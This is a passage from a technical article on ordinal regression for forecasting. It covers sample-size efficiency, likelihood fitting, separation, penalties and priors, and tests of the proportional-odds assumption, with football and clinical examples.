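| 4 or higher | 60 | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 5 or higher | 20 | 0.29 | 3.5 times |
| 6 | 15 | 0.09 | 10.6 times |

Even the best split is equivalent to throwing away 44% of the patients, and the worst is equivalent to throwing away 91%. These figures assume that the treatment has the same slope at every split. If it doesn't, the full model and the binary models estimate different quantities, and comparing them is much less meaningful.

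John Whitehead published a formula in 1993 that predicts such losses before anyone collects data. It gives the total number of patients that a trial with two equal groups needs to detect a log odds ratio d:

n = 12(z_1 + z_2)² / [d²(1 − Σp³)]

Here z_1 and z_2 depend on the significance level and on the chance of detecting the effect, and the values of p are the proportions of patients in each category, averaged over the two groups. The categories affect the required sample size only through 1 − Σp³. The sum Σp³ is the chance that three randomly chosen patients all fall in the same category, so the trial needs more patients when many of them are tied on the outcome.

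The statistical efficiency of an ordered outcome, relative to a continuous outcome without ties, is 1 minus the sum of the cubed category proportions. Two equal-sized categories give 1 − 2 × 0.5³ = 0.75, and five give 1 − 5 × 0.2³ = 0.96, so a study with two categories needs 28% more cases than one with five to reach the same precision. Using more than five categories adds little because efficiency can rise only from 0.96 to 1.

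How evenly the cases are spread across the categories also matters. The University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* works through one of Whitehead's examples, which has four categories from very good to poor, with almost half the patients in "good". Its value is 0.857, lower than the 0.889 for three equal categories, and the trial needs 187 patients. By the same formula, it would need about 306 if the outcome were reduced to "good or better" against the rest.

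White and colleagues show which extra categories are worth recording. In their example, a treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome from 40% to 20%, and a trial needs 216 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting this. Separating out a very bad outcome that affects 1% of untreated patients still leaves the trial needing 216 patients. Separating out another that affects 9% lowers the number only to 212. Splitting the healthy 60% into two equal halves instead lowers it to 154.

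The same reasoning applies to football. With the example's probabilities for equally rated teams, 1 − Σp³ is 0.875. Merging draws with away wins reduces it to 0.734 (by 16%), and merging draws with home wins reduces it to 0.616 (by 30%). Splitting home wins evenly into narrow and wide wins would raise it to 0.933.

White and colleagues warn that, with such divisions, a model with one slope may imply that a treatment prevents deaths when it prevents only hospital stays. Similarly, if an attacking style produces more wins by large margins without making defeat less likely, splitting home wins by margin could distort the forecast of defeat.

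Whitehead's formula is only a guide. For Harrell's patients, it predicts an efficiency of 0.76 at one split where Harrell found 0.56, and 0.29 at another where Harrell found 0.09. The formula assumes a small effect and no other predictors, but Harrell's model included a strong additional predictor. Also, only one patient on treatment B reached level 6.

Randomised trials provide some evidence that using binary outcomes loses information. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, summarises a study of 21,435 trials, conducted with Harrell and the statistician Stephen Senn. Trials with binary outcomes were larger on average than trials with numerical outcomes, but had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The two groups tested different treatments, so the type of outcome may not explain the whole difference.

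### The log-likelihood

Once the categories are fixed, the usual way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that give the observed outcomes the highest probability. If match i had rating lead x_i and result y_i, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ, β) = Σ_i ln P(Y_i = y_i) = Σ_i ln[F(θ_{y_i} − βx_i) − F(θ_{y_i − 1} − βx_i)]

Each match contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. With the invented values θ_1 = −0.9, θ_2 = 0.3 and β = 0.6, three matches might contribute as follows:

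| Rating lead x | Result | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Draw | 0.285 | −1.25 |
| 2 | Home win | 0.711 | −0.34 |
| 2 | Away win | 0.109 | −2.22 |

The log-likelihood is the sum, −3.81. The upset in the third match accounts for more than half of it. Reversing its sign gives the total log score, a measure of forecast accuracy, so maximum likelihood finds the parameters with the best log score on the training data.

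### Climbing to the maximum

No formula gives the best parameters directly, so programs improve them step by step. For the slope, the direction of each step comes from the gradient, the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as β increases. A match with result y contributes

x × [P(Y < y) − P(Y > y)]

When the home team has a positive rating lead, a better result than the model predicted raises β, and a worse one lowers it. In the three matches, the draw contributes nothing because x is zero. The home win contributes 2 × 0.289 = 0.58, and the away win contributes −2 × 0.891 = −1.78. The total is −1.20, so a smaller β would fit these matches better.

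Newton's method also uses the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, to set the step size. Here the curvature is −1.21. If the cutpoints stay fixed, the first step changes β by −1.20/1.21 = −0.99, from 0.6 to −0.39, and raises the log-likelihood from −3.81 to −3.38. This step is slightly too large, so the second moves β back to −0.14. The third reaches −0.15, where the gradient is zero and the log-likelihood is −3.33.

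The answer implies that higher-rated home teams do worse, but three matches are too few to give a reliable result when one of them is an upset. In a real fit, the program adjusts all the slopes and cutpoints together, using a table of second derivatives (the Hessian matrix) in place of the single curvature.

Christensen's *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* describes how the clm function in R does this. The function starts with all slopes at zero and with cutpoints that make every category equally likely, which for three categories are −0.69 and 0.69. If a step is so long that the log-likelihood falls, clm halves it until the log-likelihood rises. For the wine ratings described earlier, with temperature and skin contact as predictors, clm needed six steps and no halving.

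Step-by-step methods can get stuck on a minor peak when a function has several. Christensen reports that Pratt and Burridge independently showed in 1981 that this cannot happen with the basic model, because its log-likelihood is concave (it never curves upwards). The logarithm of the probability that a logistic distribution puts between two points is a concave function of those points. In the model, the points are θ_k − βx and θ_{k−1} − βx, which are linear in the parameters. Each match therefore adds a concave term to the log-likelihood, and a sum of concave functions is concave. Models that also let the amount of noise vary with the predictors lose this guarantee.

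The cutpoints also have to stay in increasing order, or some probabilities would be negative. The clm function treats cutpoints in the wrong order as an infinitely bad fit, so the search halves its step until they are in order again. Other programs, including polr in R, estimate different quantities, such as the first cutpoint and the logarithms of the gaps between neighbouring cutpoints. In the football example, these are −0.9 and ln 1.2 = 0.18. Any value of the logarithm gives a positive gap, so the cutpoints stay in order. Christensen prefers to estimate the cutpoints directly because Newton's method usually converges faster that way.

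### Infinite estimates and empty categories

A concave log-likelihood may keep rising without reaching a peak, a problem called separation. Suppose a predictor marks matches at a neutral ground, and the nominal home team won all six such matches in the data. Raising the predictor's slope increases the probability of those six results and affects no other match, so the best value is infinity. From only six matches, the model then gives the nominal home team a 100% chance of winning the next one at a neutral ground.

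Software does not always flag infinite estimates. Kosmidis (2013), in *Improved estimation in cumulative link models*, fitted the wine ratings with a separate temperature slope at each cutpoint. No judge gave the lowest rating to a wine made at a warm temperature or the highest to one made at a cold temperature, so three of the estimates were infinite. The program reported convergence and printed 28.90 for one of them, with a standard error of 193,126. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives almost zero, which a careless reader would take to mean that the parameter has no effect. An analyst can confirm that an estimate is infinite by refitting the model with a stricter stopping rule, which will make an infinite estimate grow but barely change a finite one.

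Empty categories have a milder effect. If a middle category has no observations, the cutpoints on either side of it become equal. If the empty category is at the end of the scale, its cutpoint becomes infinite. Kosmidis notes that the slopes can still be finite and are the same as if the analyst had merged the empty category with a neighbour. But the forecast gives the empty category a probability of exactly zero, so the log score is infinitely bad if that outcome occurs.

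### Bias reduction, penalties and priors

Kosmidis's method corrects the main part of the small-sample bias in maximum likelihood estimates. The correction is the same as adding small amounts to the counts in the data and refitting the model. The amounts depend on the current estimates, so the program repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

When there are no predictors, the method adds one half to the counts in the first and last categories and leaves the others alone. Suppose a new league has played ten matches, with no away wins, four draws and six home wins. Maximum likelihood gives probabilities of 0, 0.40 and 0.60. The adjusted counts are 0.5, 4 and 6.5, which give 0.045, 0.364 and 0.591.

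Adding the same constant to every count makes the result depend on how the analyst lays out the table. Kosmidis shows this with 35 artificial cases in two groups. With one half added to every cell, the slope was −1.10 when the second group occupied two rows and −1.49 when it occupied one. The P-values were 0.106 and 0.045, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The bias-reduced slope was −1.76 in both layouts.

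Kosmidis checked every possible table with four categories and two groups of three, five or ten cases, and found that the bias-reduced slope was always finite. However, the method is designed to estimate parameters accurately, while a forecaster wants accurate probabilities. It also tends to move probability from the middle categories to the lowest and highest, as it did with draws in the new league, and Kosmidis's results do not establish that this improves forecasts.

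A penalty takes a different approach. Ridge regression maximises

ℓ(θ, β) − (λ/2)Σβ²

where the sum runs over the slopes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Large slopes now have a cost, so none of them can become infinite. Take the six matches at a neutral ground, with equally rated teams in each and the other parameters fixed at their invented values. With λ = 1, the neutral-ground slope is 1.45 and the forecast for another such match is a 76% chance of a win for the nominal home team. Without the penalty the forecast is 100%, and without the neutral-ground predictor it is 43%. Penalising only the slopes leaves the cutpoints free to match the overall frequencies of the results, but it does not help with an empty category at the end of the scale.

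Kosmidis has several objections to ridge penalties. The size of the penalty depends on the units of the predictors. Measuring the rating lead in single Elo points instead of hundreds, for example, changes the slope from 0.6 to 0.006 and makes its penalty 10,000 times smaller. Forecasters usually put all predictors on a common scale first to avoid this. They normally choose λ by cross-validation, which fits the model repeatedly with part of the data held out, and different measures of error can lead to different choices. The usual standard errors and tests no longer apply, although this matters less for a forecast than for a study of causes.

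Penalties do not always improve predictions. *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, a simulation study of binary outcomes, reports that shrinking the slopes improves predictions on average but may not in a given data set. There is no obvious reason why shrinkage would be more reliable for ordinal outcomes.

Bayesian estimation expresses similar ideas through prior distributions, which describe what parameter values are plausible before the data arrive. The ridge estimate with λ = 1 is the most probable set of slopes under normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, if the cutpoints have a flat prior. It is often easier to put a prior on the category probabilities of a typical case than on the cutpoints directly, since most forecasters know more about how often matches are drawn than about the value of θ_2.

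One common prior, the Dirichlet distribution, works like a set of imaginary earlier results. In the new league, adding one imaginary match of each kind changes the counts from 0, 4 and 6 to 1, 5 and 7, which gives probabilities of 0.077, 0.385 and 0.538. A forecaster with records from similar leagues could add imaginary matches in the proportions found in those records instead of in equal numbers.

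### Using only what was known at the time

A forecasting model must use predictor values that will be available when the forecast is due. For football, this means using the ratings from before each match. Elo ratings rise after a win, so end-of-season ratings partly reflect the results the model is meant to predict. A model fitted to them would look more accurate on past matches than it would be on new ones. Similarly, team line-ups can be used in a forecast made half an hour before kick-off, but not in one made the day before.

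Schwerter, Krivošija and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors*, followed this rule when they forecast exam grades in a university mathematics course. They fitted a new model each week, using records of online study only up to that week.

The forecaster must also decide how much history to use. An expanding window keeps every past case and adds new ones as they arrive. A rolling window keeps only recent cases, such as those from the last three seasons. More data make the estimates more precise, but old data may describe conditions that no longer hold. If home advantage weakens, for example, the true cutpoints rise, and estimates based on twenty seasons will adjust slowly.

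As a rough illustration of the trade-off, suppose the forecaster wants only the overall frequency of home wins, about 43%. One season of 380 matches gives an estimate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and ten seasons give one with a standard error of 0.8. The single season has the smaller average squared error only if the ten-season frequency differs from the current one by more than about 2.4 points. Slopes may change at a different rate from cutpoints, so the best window for one may not suit the other.

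A compromise is to keep all the matches but give older ones less weight. Christensen's form of the log-likelihood allows this by multiplying each match's contribution by a weight. The weight might halve for every two seasons of a match's age. The forecaster can choose the rate of decline, or the length of a window, by comparing how well each option forecasts past seasons using only data from before each season.

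Schwerter and colleagues used the estimates and their uncertainty from one year's 307 students as the prior for the next year's 323. In week 2, this reduced the ordinal model's misclassifications by 42% compared with default priors, and by week 4 the model's accuracy was 77%. The gains came mostly in the early weeks, when there was little data on the new students.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because a forecast counted as correct if it was within three levels of the true grade, on a scale of 11 levels. For a student in the middle of the scale, seven of the 11 possible forecasts would therefore count as correct. The figure also does not measure how good the predicted probabilities were. The two years had the same lecturer and materials, which made it easier for estimates from one year to work in the next.

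### How many cases a model needs

Recent guidance on sample size deals mainly with other kinds of outcome. For example, *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) focuses on binary outcomes. The best-known rule is ten events per predictor, so a model with ten predictors of a disease needs at least 100 people who develop it. Other recommendations range from five to 20 events per predictor. Shamsutdinova and colleagues consider such rules too simple because they don't account for how strong the predictors are and how closely they are related.

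Newer sample-size formulas instead start from a target, usually that overfitting should exaggerate the slopes by no more than about 10%. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) cites methods for binary, continuous, time-to-event and multinomial outcomes.

A forecaster with an ordinal outcome can calculate the minimum sample size using the method for multinomial models. *Prediction model for recommending coronary artery calcium score screening (CAC-prob)* used this method for calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, recorded in three ordered levels, and reported a minimum of 328 patients. A proportional-odds model probably needs fewer, because it has fewer parameters than the multinomial logit.

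Simulation can show more directly how sample size affects forecast accuracy. The forecaster assumes plausible cutpoints and slopes, generates many data sets of a given size, fits the model to each and measures how well it forecasts a large set of new cases. The University of Virginia Library provides R code for generating such data and fitting the model, but uses the results to estimate the chance of detecting an effect, not forecast accuracy.

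Shamsutdinova and colleagues distinguish two standards for sample size. A sample can be large enough for fitted models to reach the target on average, or large enough for, say, 80% of them to reach it. The second is usually more useful to a forecaster, who will have only one data set and could get an unlucky one.

### Carrying uncertainty into the probabilities

Parameter estimates are uncertain even with a good sample, and a forecast that uses only the best estimates ignores this uncertainty. To account for it, forecasters can draw many plausible sets of parameters, calculate the category probabilities for each set and average them. The draws can come from a Bayesian posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data, or from refitting the model to random resamples of the original cases (bootstrap samples).

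Suppose that the football slope is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.15, as a small data set might give, and that the cutpoints are known exactly. For a home team with a 500-point lead, the forecasts are:

| Method | Away win | Draw | Home win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.937 |
| Averaged over plausible slopes | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.922 |

Averaging slightly lowers the favourite's chance of winning and raises the chance of an upset by more than a quarter. When the ratings are equal, uncertainty about the slope has no effect, because the slope is multiplied by zero. Averaging matters most far from most of the data, as in the Challenger forecast, where a small error in the temperature slope becomes a large error in the linear predictor.

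The spread of the individual draws also shows how uncertain a forecast is. *A general sample size framework* uses simulated distributions of each person's predicted risk to judge whether a planned study is large enough. In the football example, the middle 95% of plausible slopes runs from about 0.31 to 0.89, and the corresponding chances of an away win at a 500-point lead run from 8% down to 0.5%. The right forecast to issue is still 2.6%, but the range shows that more data could change it considerably.

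## Checking the shared-slope assumption

The proportional-odds model has one slope per predictor because it assumes that the predictor has the same effect at every cutpoint. To state this exactly, suppose a forecaster splits the outcome at each cutpoint in turn and fits a separate binary logistic regression to each split:

logit P(Y ≤ k) = θ_k − β_k x, for k = 1, …, K − 1

Liu, He and colleagues (2023) write the assumption as β_1 = β_2 = … = β_{K−1} in *On testing proportional odds assumptions for proportional odds models*. The equality has to hold for each predictor. These β's are the slopes that the regressions would give with unlimited data. Estimates from a real sample always differ somewhat, so a forecaster needs to know whether they differ by more than chance would explain and whether the difference is large enough to make the forecasts worse.

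The assumption holds when a predictor shifts the centre of the hidden quantity's distribution without changing its spread. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on human-computer interaction research, therefore suggests fitting a model in which the spread can vary and checking whether the spread differs between conditions. Agresti (1999), in *Modelling Ordered Categorical Data*, warns that in many applications predictors affect the spread as well as the centre.

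### Predictors that push outcomes to both extremes

The clearest violations come from predictors that make both ends of the scale more likely. For example, a risky operation might cure some patients and kill others. The attacking and defensive football teams mentioned earlier are another example.

Suppose the teams have equal ratings. For defensive teams, the probabilities are the earlier ones of 0.289 for an away win, 0.285 for a draw and 0.426 for a home win. For attacking teams, suppose they are 0.33, 0.20 and 0.47. Attacking play makes both an away win and a home win more likely, so its slope is −0.19 at the first cutpoint and 0.18 at the second. A shared slope would be close to zero, and the forecaster might discard a useful predictor as a result. If half the matches were of each kind, the proportional-odds model would forecast roughly 0.31, 0.24 and 0.45 for all of them.

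*The proportional odds restriction* (Merkle, 2025) shows the same cancellation in survey data from 2010. The outcome is marital status, which has an order here (never married, married, divorced) because the data include no remarried people. Merkle used a stage model, which estimates the chance of staying at each stage among people who have reached it. The effect of time spent on email was −0.004 with a shared slope. Separate slopes gave 0.040 for staying single and −0.080 for staying married.

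### Plotting the slopes by cutpoint

The simplest check is to fit the separate binary regressions and plot each predictor's slope against the cutpoint. If the assumption holds, each predictor's points should lie close to a horizontal line.

O'Connell and Liu (2011), in *Model Diagnostics for Proportional and Partial Proportional Odds Models*, did this for 2,687 American children at the end of kindergarten. The outcome is the highest of five reading skills that a child had mastered, with 0 for none. Three of their seven predictors had these slopes:

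| Split | Minority status | Family socioeconomic status | Parents often read to child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or higher | −1.21 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Level 2 or higher | −0.49 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Level 3 or higher | −0.47 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Level 4 or higher | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Level 5 | 0.17 | 1.12 | 2.00 |
| Shared slope | −0.43 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

The shared slope fits minority status poorly. The separate slope for reaching level 1 has a standard error of 0.18 and is more than four standard errors from the shared slope. Under the separate slope, minority status multiplies a child's odds of reaching level 1 by 0.30, compared with 0.65 under the shared slope. The proportional-odds model would therefore understate the risk that a child from a minority could not yet identify letters.

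The slope of 2.00 for reading to the child rests on little data, though it looks just as alarming. Its standard error is 0.72, because only 111 children reached level 5 and only two of those had parents who read to them less often. A plot of the slopes would show this uncertainty only if it had error bars.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not show how much the slopes differ from one another, because the regressions use the same children and their estimates are correlated. *Checking proportionality of odds*, a statistician's article with R code, plots narrower intervals that leave out the uncertainty the slopes share, so that a reader can compare the slopes roughly as if they were independent.

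The pattern across predictors can suggest why the slopes vary. If one predictor's slopes vary and the others are steady, that predictor probably has a different effect in different parts of the scale. If every predictor's slopes grow or shrink together, the link function may be wrong. Agresti's suggestions for a poor fit include using an asymmetric link and adding terms, such as interactions, to the linear predictor. A forecaster can try these before giving up the shared slopes.

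Merging categories is a poor remedy, as the earlier simulation suggested. When Hannah (2012) asked in *regrouping to satisfy proportional odds* whether merging was reasonable, Harrell replied that it generally helps only if some categories are in the wrong order.

### How noisy the slopes are

Slopes by cutpoint can vary widely even when the assumption is exactly true. Harrell simulated ten trials of 210 people in which treatment multiplied the odds of a higher outcome by 0.3 at every cutpoint. The outcome had seven levels, and the untreated group's probabilities came from the 100 patients on treatment A in the data described earlier. The estimated odds ratios covered these ranges:

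| Split | Untreated people at or above it | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 96% | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 2 or higher | 88% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3 or higher | 62% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 4 or higher | 43% | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 5 or higher | 16% | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 14% | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The estimates are most erratic at the ends of the scale, where few people fall on one side of the split. In the second trial, they were 0.39, 0.26, 0.41, 0.41, 1.00 and 1.00. This whole pattern was due to chance, but an analyst who saw only that trial could easily conclude that the treatment had no effect on the most severe outcomes, and could probably think of a medical reason for it.

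Slopes in real data can also vary less across cutpoints than this. In course slides on ordinal regression, Shepherd (2023) related the stage of cervical disease to CD4 count, a measure of immune health, and estimated slopes of −0.21, −0.13, −0.23 and −0.15 at the four cutpoints. The shared slope was −0.19, well inside all four confidence intervals.

### The score test

A formal test calculates how often differences as large as the observed ones would arise if the true slopes were equal. Peterson and Harrell derived several such tests in *Partial Proportional Odds Models for Ordinal Response Variables* (1990). One of them, the score test, is familiar because SAS prints it automatically with every proportional-odds model.

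The score test needs only the fitted proportional-odds model. The program calculates how steeply the log-likelihood would rise from its value at the shared slopes if the slope at each cutpoint could vary separately. It combines these gradients into one statistic and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of extra slopes in the more general model. With K outcome categories, this is (K − 2) times the number of predictors, or ten for four categories and five predictors.

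That comparison is accurate only in large samples. In small ones, the test rejects the assumption too often, and rare categories are one reason. By the formula given earlier, no case can contribute more than x to the gradient of a shared slope. The gradient for a single cutpoint has no such limit. For a case in a category next to cutpoint k, the size of the contribution is

x × P(Y ≤ k) × P(Y > k) / P(Y = y)

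If half the probability lies on each side of the cutpoint, the contribution is 12.5 times as large when the category has a probability of 0.02 as when it has a probability of 0.25. A few cases that happen to fall in a rare middle category can therefore produce a large test statistic, and in a small sample the chi-squared distribution understates how often this happens.

Liu and colleagues measured the problem by simulating 1,000 data sets for each of many settings. When the assumption is true, a test at the 5% level should reject it in 5% of data sets. With one predictor and three categories, the score test did so except in samples of 50, where it rejected far too often. With four predictors and four categories, it still rejected far too often in samples of 200.

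SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* gives an example in which the test rejects equal slopes with a P-value of 0.0067, but warns that the test is "very anticonservative", meaning it rejects too readily. A separate SAS note gives the rule of thumb that the sample is large enough if every cell in a table of the outcome against each predictor contains about five or more cases.

### The Brant test

Rollin Brant proposed a different test in *Assessing proportionality in the proportional odds model for ordinal logistic regression* (1990). The test compares the slopes of the separate binary regressions, allowing for the correlation between the slope estimates. For one predictor and three categories, it divides the difference between the two slopes by its standard error and squares the result. With more predictors and cutpoints, it combines all the differences into one chi-squared statistic, with the same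 degrees of freedom as the score test.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the Brant test stayed closer to the 5% level than the score test in small samples, but it also rejected too often with four predictors and 100 cases or fewer. The Brant test cannot be computed if one of the binary regressions has infinite estimates, which can easily happen when few cases fall on one side of a cutpoint.

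Brant thought this overall version spread its power over so many possible differences that it might detect none of them, and that a rejection did not show what was wrong. Brant preferred a test for a single pattern, in which all the slopes at one cutpoint differ from those at another by the same factor. That test has only K − 2 degrees of freedom. According to *Checking proportionality of odds*, software generally still provides the overall version, along with a separate test for each predictor.

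The overall test and the separate tests for each predictor can lead to different conclusions. In a dental pain study that SAS uses as an example, the overall score test gave a P-value of 0.009, while the separate tests gave 0.18 for research centre, 0.17 for pain at the start and 0.07 for treatment. At the 5% level, an analyst would reject the assumption overall but not for any one predictor.

### The likelihood-ratio test

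The likelihood-ratio test compares two fitted models, one with shared slopes and one with a separate slope at each cutpoint. It doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods and compares the result with the same chi-squared distribution. In Merkle's example, adding the second slope lowers the deviance (minus twice the log-likelihood) from 8,208.7 to 8,203.8. This drop of 4.9, with one degree of freedom, gives a P-value of about 0.03. Neither slope differs clearly from zero on its own (P-values of 0.22 and 0.06), but there is some evidence that they differ from each other.

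The model with separate slopes may be impossible to fit. Cumulative probability curves with different slopes cross somewhere, and beyond that point the model gives a category a negative probability. Wolfe and Gould's approximation avoids this problem by taking the slopes from the binary regressions. Liu and colleagues found that in small samples its false-positive rate stayed closer to 5% than that of the exact likelihood-ratio test. The approximation's statistic can occasionally be negative, which has no sensible interpretation.

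When a sample is large and the violation is clear, the choice of test hardly matters. Liu and colleagues applied five tests to data on three levels of depression in older people, and the P-values ranged only from 0.003 to 0.008.

### What a significant result is worth

A forecaster can't use a test of the shared-slope assumption to judge whether a violation matters, even if the test rejects a true assumption exactly 5% of the time. The test can miss a serious violation in a small sample and will detect a trivial violation in a large sample.

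One of Harrell's simulations can be used to quantify both problems. Three ordered outcomes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in one group and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 in another, so the true slopes are 0.44 at the lower cutpoint and 0.81 at the upper one. Harrell found that, with n people in each group, the estimated difference between the slopes has a variance of about 4.67/n. With 100 in each group, the standard error is 0.22, so a test at the 5% level would detect the true difference of 0.37 only about 40% of the time. With 20,000 in each group, the standard error is 0.015, and the test would detect a difference of just 0.05 about 90% of the time.

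The violation that the smaller study would usually miss is large enough to affect forecasts. Harrell also fitted the proportional-odds model to 20,000 cases in these proportions. The estimated probability of the middle outcome was 0.16 in the first group and 0.14 in the second, but the true figures are 0.20 and 0.10. According to the SAS note, a non-significant score test reliably shows that the assumption is adequate, but this example suggests otherwise.

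Conversely, the test can reject equal slopes over a difference that few users of a forecast would care about. *Body roundness index and self-reported oral health among US adults* uses survey data to relate a measure of body shape to oral health in five categories, from excellent to poor. The test rejected equal slopes with a P-value of 0.011, although the odds ratios per point of the index were similar at the four cutpoints (1.065, 1.077, 1.078 and 1.099). For someone with a 10% chance of poor oral health, a five-point rise in the index would increase that chance to 15.1% with the last of these odds ratios and to 14.0% with a shared one of 1.08.

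Test results also depend on the sample and the software. O'Connell and Liu tested minority status in the full set of children and in two random subsamples of about 10%. The P-value was below 0.0001 in the full set, but 0.36 and 0.003 in the subsamples. For reading to the child, three programs gave P-values of 0.006, 0.043 and 0.078 on the full data set. O'Connell and Liu called the situation disheartening and recommended looking at the binary regressions instead.

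Many analysts report no check. *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes*, a review of COVID-19 trials, counted eight of 18 trials that assessed the assumption, and two of those eight found evidence against it. *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials* (2025) reports that some trials responded to a violation by reducing the outcome to two categories, and others by dropping the predictor that violated the assumption. These responses can be worse than the violation, because reducing the outcome has the drawbacks described earlier and dropping the predictor loses whatever it contributed.

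### Comparing the predicted probabilities

For a forecaster, a more useful check is to measure how much the assumption changes the forecasts. Harrell's method has four steps:

1. Choose the cases for which the probabilities matter. For football, these might be matches with rating leads of −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 points.
2. Fit the proportional-odds model, a partial proportional-odds model that frees the slopes of the suspect predictors, and a multinomial logit.
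3. Calculate every category's probability for the chosen cases from each model, and take the differences.
4. Repeat the fitting and the comparison on bootstrap samples to get a confidence interval for each difference.

The last step matters because the flexible models also have errors. A difference from the multinomial logit may mean that the shared slopes are wrong, or only that the multinomial logit has overfitted. Observed proportions are also an imperfect standard of comparison, since they can be very noisy in small groups. The *impactPO* function described in R Documentation carries out steps 2 to 4.

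Harrell applied the method to the 148 patients described earlier. With the rare levels merged into their neighbours, five levels remained. The partial model freed only the treatment slope. Harrell compared the models for patients on each treatment with an initial severity of 4, and obtained these results:

| Model | Parameters | Deviance | AIC | Mean difference from shared slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
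| Shared slopes | 6 | 395.6 | 407.6 | – |
| Partial | 9 | 393.1 | 411.1 | 0.021 |
| Multinomial | 12 | 388.4 | 412.4 | 0.042 |

The AIC (Akaike information criterion) estimates how well a model would forecast new cases by adding two points to the deviance for each parameter, and lower values are better. The flexible models fit these patients more closely, as they almost always will, but not by enough to offset the penalty for their extra parameters. The improvement in fit is also not significant in likelihood-ratio tests, with P-values of 0.48 against the partial model and 0.30 against the multinomial. The second P-value is only a rough guide, because the proportional-odds model is not an exact special case of the multinomial logit when a predictor is continuous.

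The last column is the average absolute difference in probability, which was 2.1 percentage points for the partial model and 4.2 for the multinomial. Differences of that size could matter in practice, but there were too few data to show whether they were real. For a patient on treatment B, the 95% interval for the difference between the proportional-odds and multinomial probabilities of level 4 ran from −0.27 to 0.04. Harrell's output contains 20 such intervals, and two exclude zero, although the article mentions only one. In the clearer case, the proportional-odds model appears to have given patients on treatment A too low a probability of level 3, by 1 to 15 percentage points.

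Harrell concluded that the proportional-odds model was the best choice for these data. That conclusion is reasonable for 148 patients, but it does not establish that the slopes are equal. With 1,500 patients and the same average differences, the intervals would be about a third as wide, and a flexible model might well have the better AIC.

### How large a violation has to be

Harrell also worked out how wrong a shared slope can be before a separate estimate becomes more accurate. Suppose the forecaster wants the treatment slope at one cutpoint. A binary regression at that cutpoint gives an estimate with variance u and almost no bias. The proportional-odds model gives one with a smaller variance v and a bias b, the difference between the shared slope and the true slope there. Their mean squared errors are u and v + b², so the shared slope is more accurate as long as

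|b| < √(u − v)

For the 148 patients, v is 0.329² = 0.108. The binary regression is most precise at the split for level 4 or higher, where its variance is 0.193. The limit there is √0.085 = 0.29, or a factor of 1.34 in the odds ratio. At the other splits, the factor ranges from 1.44 to 2.77. So even if the shared odds ratio is off by about a third for level 4 or higher, it is about as accurate as the binary regression's estimate for that split.

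The limit shrinks as the data grow. With ten times as many patients, both variances would be a tenth as large and the factor at level 4 would fall from 1.34 to about 1.10. A forecaster who accepted the shared slopes with a small data set should repeat the check when more cases arrive. *Partially Regularized Ordinal Regression to Adjust Teams' Scoring for Strength of Schedule* (2025), a study of American football, uses a penalised method that can relax the assumption during fitting, which avoids an all-or-nothing decision.

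### Sound comparisons and unsound probabilities

Much of the disagreement about how serious a violation is comes from mixing up two uses of the model. Medical researchers usually use it to find out which of two treatments gives better outcomes overall, while forecasters use it to estimate the probability of each outcome for a particular case. On the same data, the proportional-odds model can be good for comparing treatments but bad for estimating these probabilities.

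Group comparisons are robust because they are closely connected to the Wilcoxon test, a standard test that compares two groups by ranking all their outcomes. The test measures concordance, the chance that a random member of one group has a higher outcome than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Harrell (2022), in *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model*, simulated 8,400 trials, many with severe violations of the shared-slope assumption. When treatment was the only predictor, the formula OR^0.65/(1 + OR^0.65) predicted the concordance from the model's odds ratio (OR) with an average error of 0.004. The odds ratio therefore still shows which group tends to have higher outcomes when the slopes differ.

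An example from Harrell (2021) has two groups of 180 people and three outcomes. The odds ratio is 0.795 at the lower cutpoint and 2.5 at the upper one, so the second group has more people at both ends of the scale. The shared odds ratio is 1.114. It implies a concordance of 0.518, and the actual figure is 0.514. As a statement that the groups are nearly level overall, the shared odds ratio is right. The fitted probabilities are another matter:

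| Group | | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Observed | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| First | Fitted | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Second | Observed | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Second | Fitted | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The middle outcome was five times as common in the first group as in the second, but the model gives it almost the same probability in both. Harrell quotes Stephen Senn's argument that anyone who would accept a two-way split at either cutpoint has little reason to object to the proportional-odds model's compromise between them. That argument supports 1.114 well as a summary of the comparison, but not the model's forecast of a 17% chance of the middle outcome in the second group, where it occurred 6% of the time.

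A single set of slopes cannot represent a cycle in which group A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. *Checking proportionality of odds* points out that the Wilcoxon comparison can produce such a cycle when the model fits badly enough.

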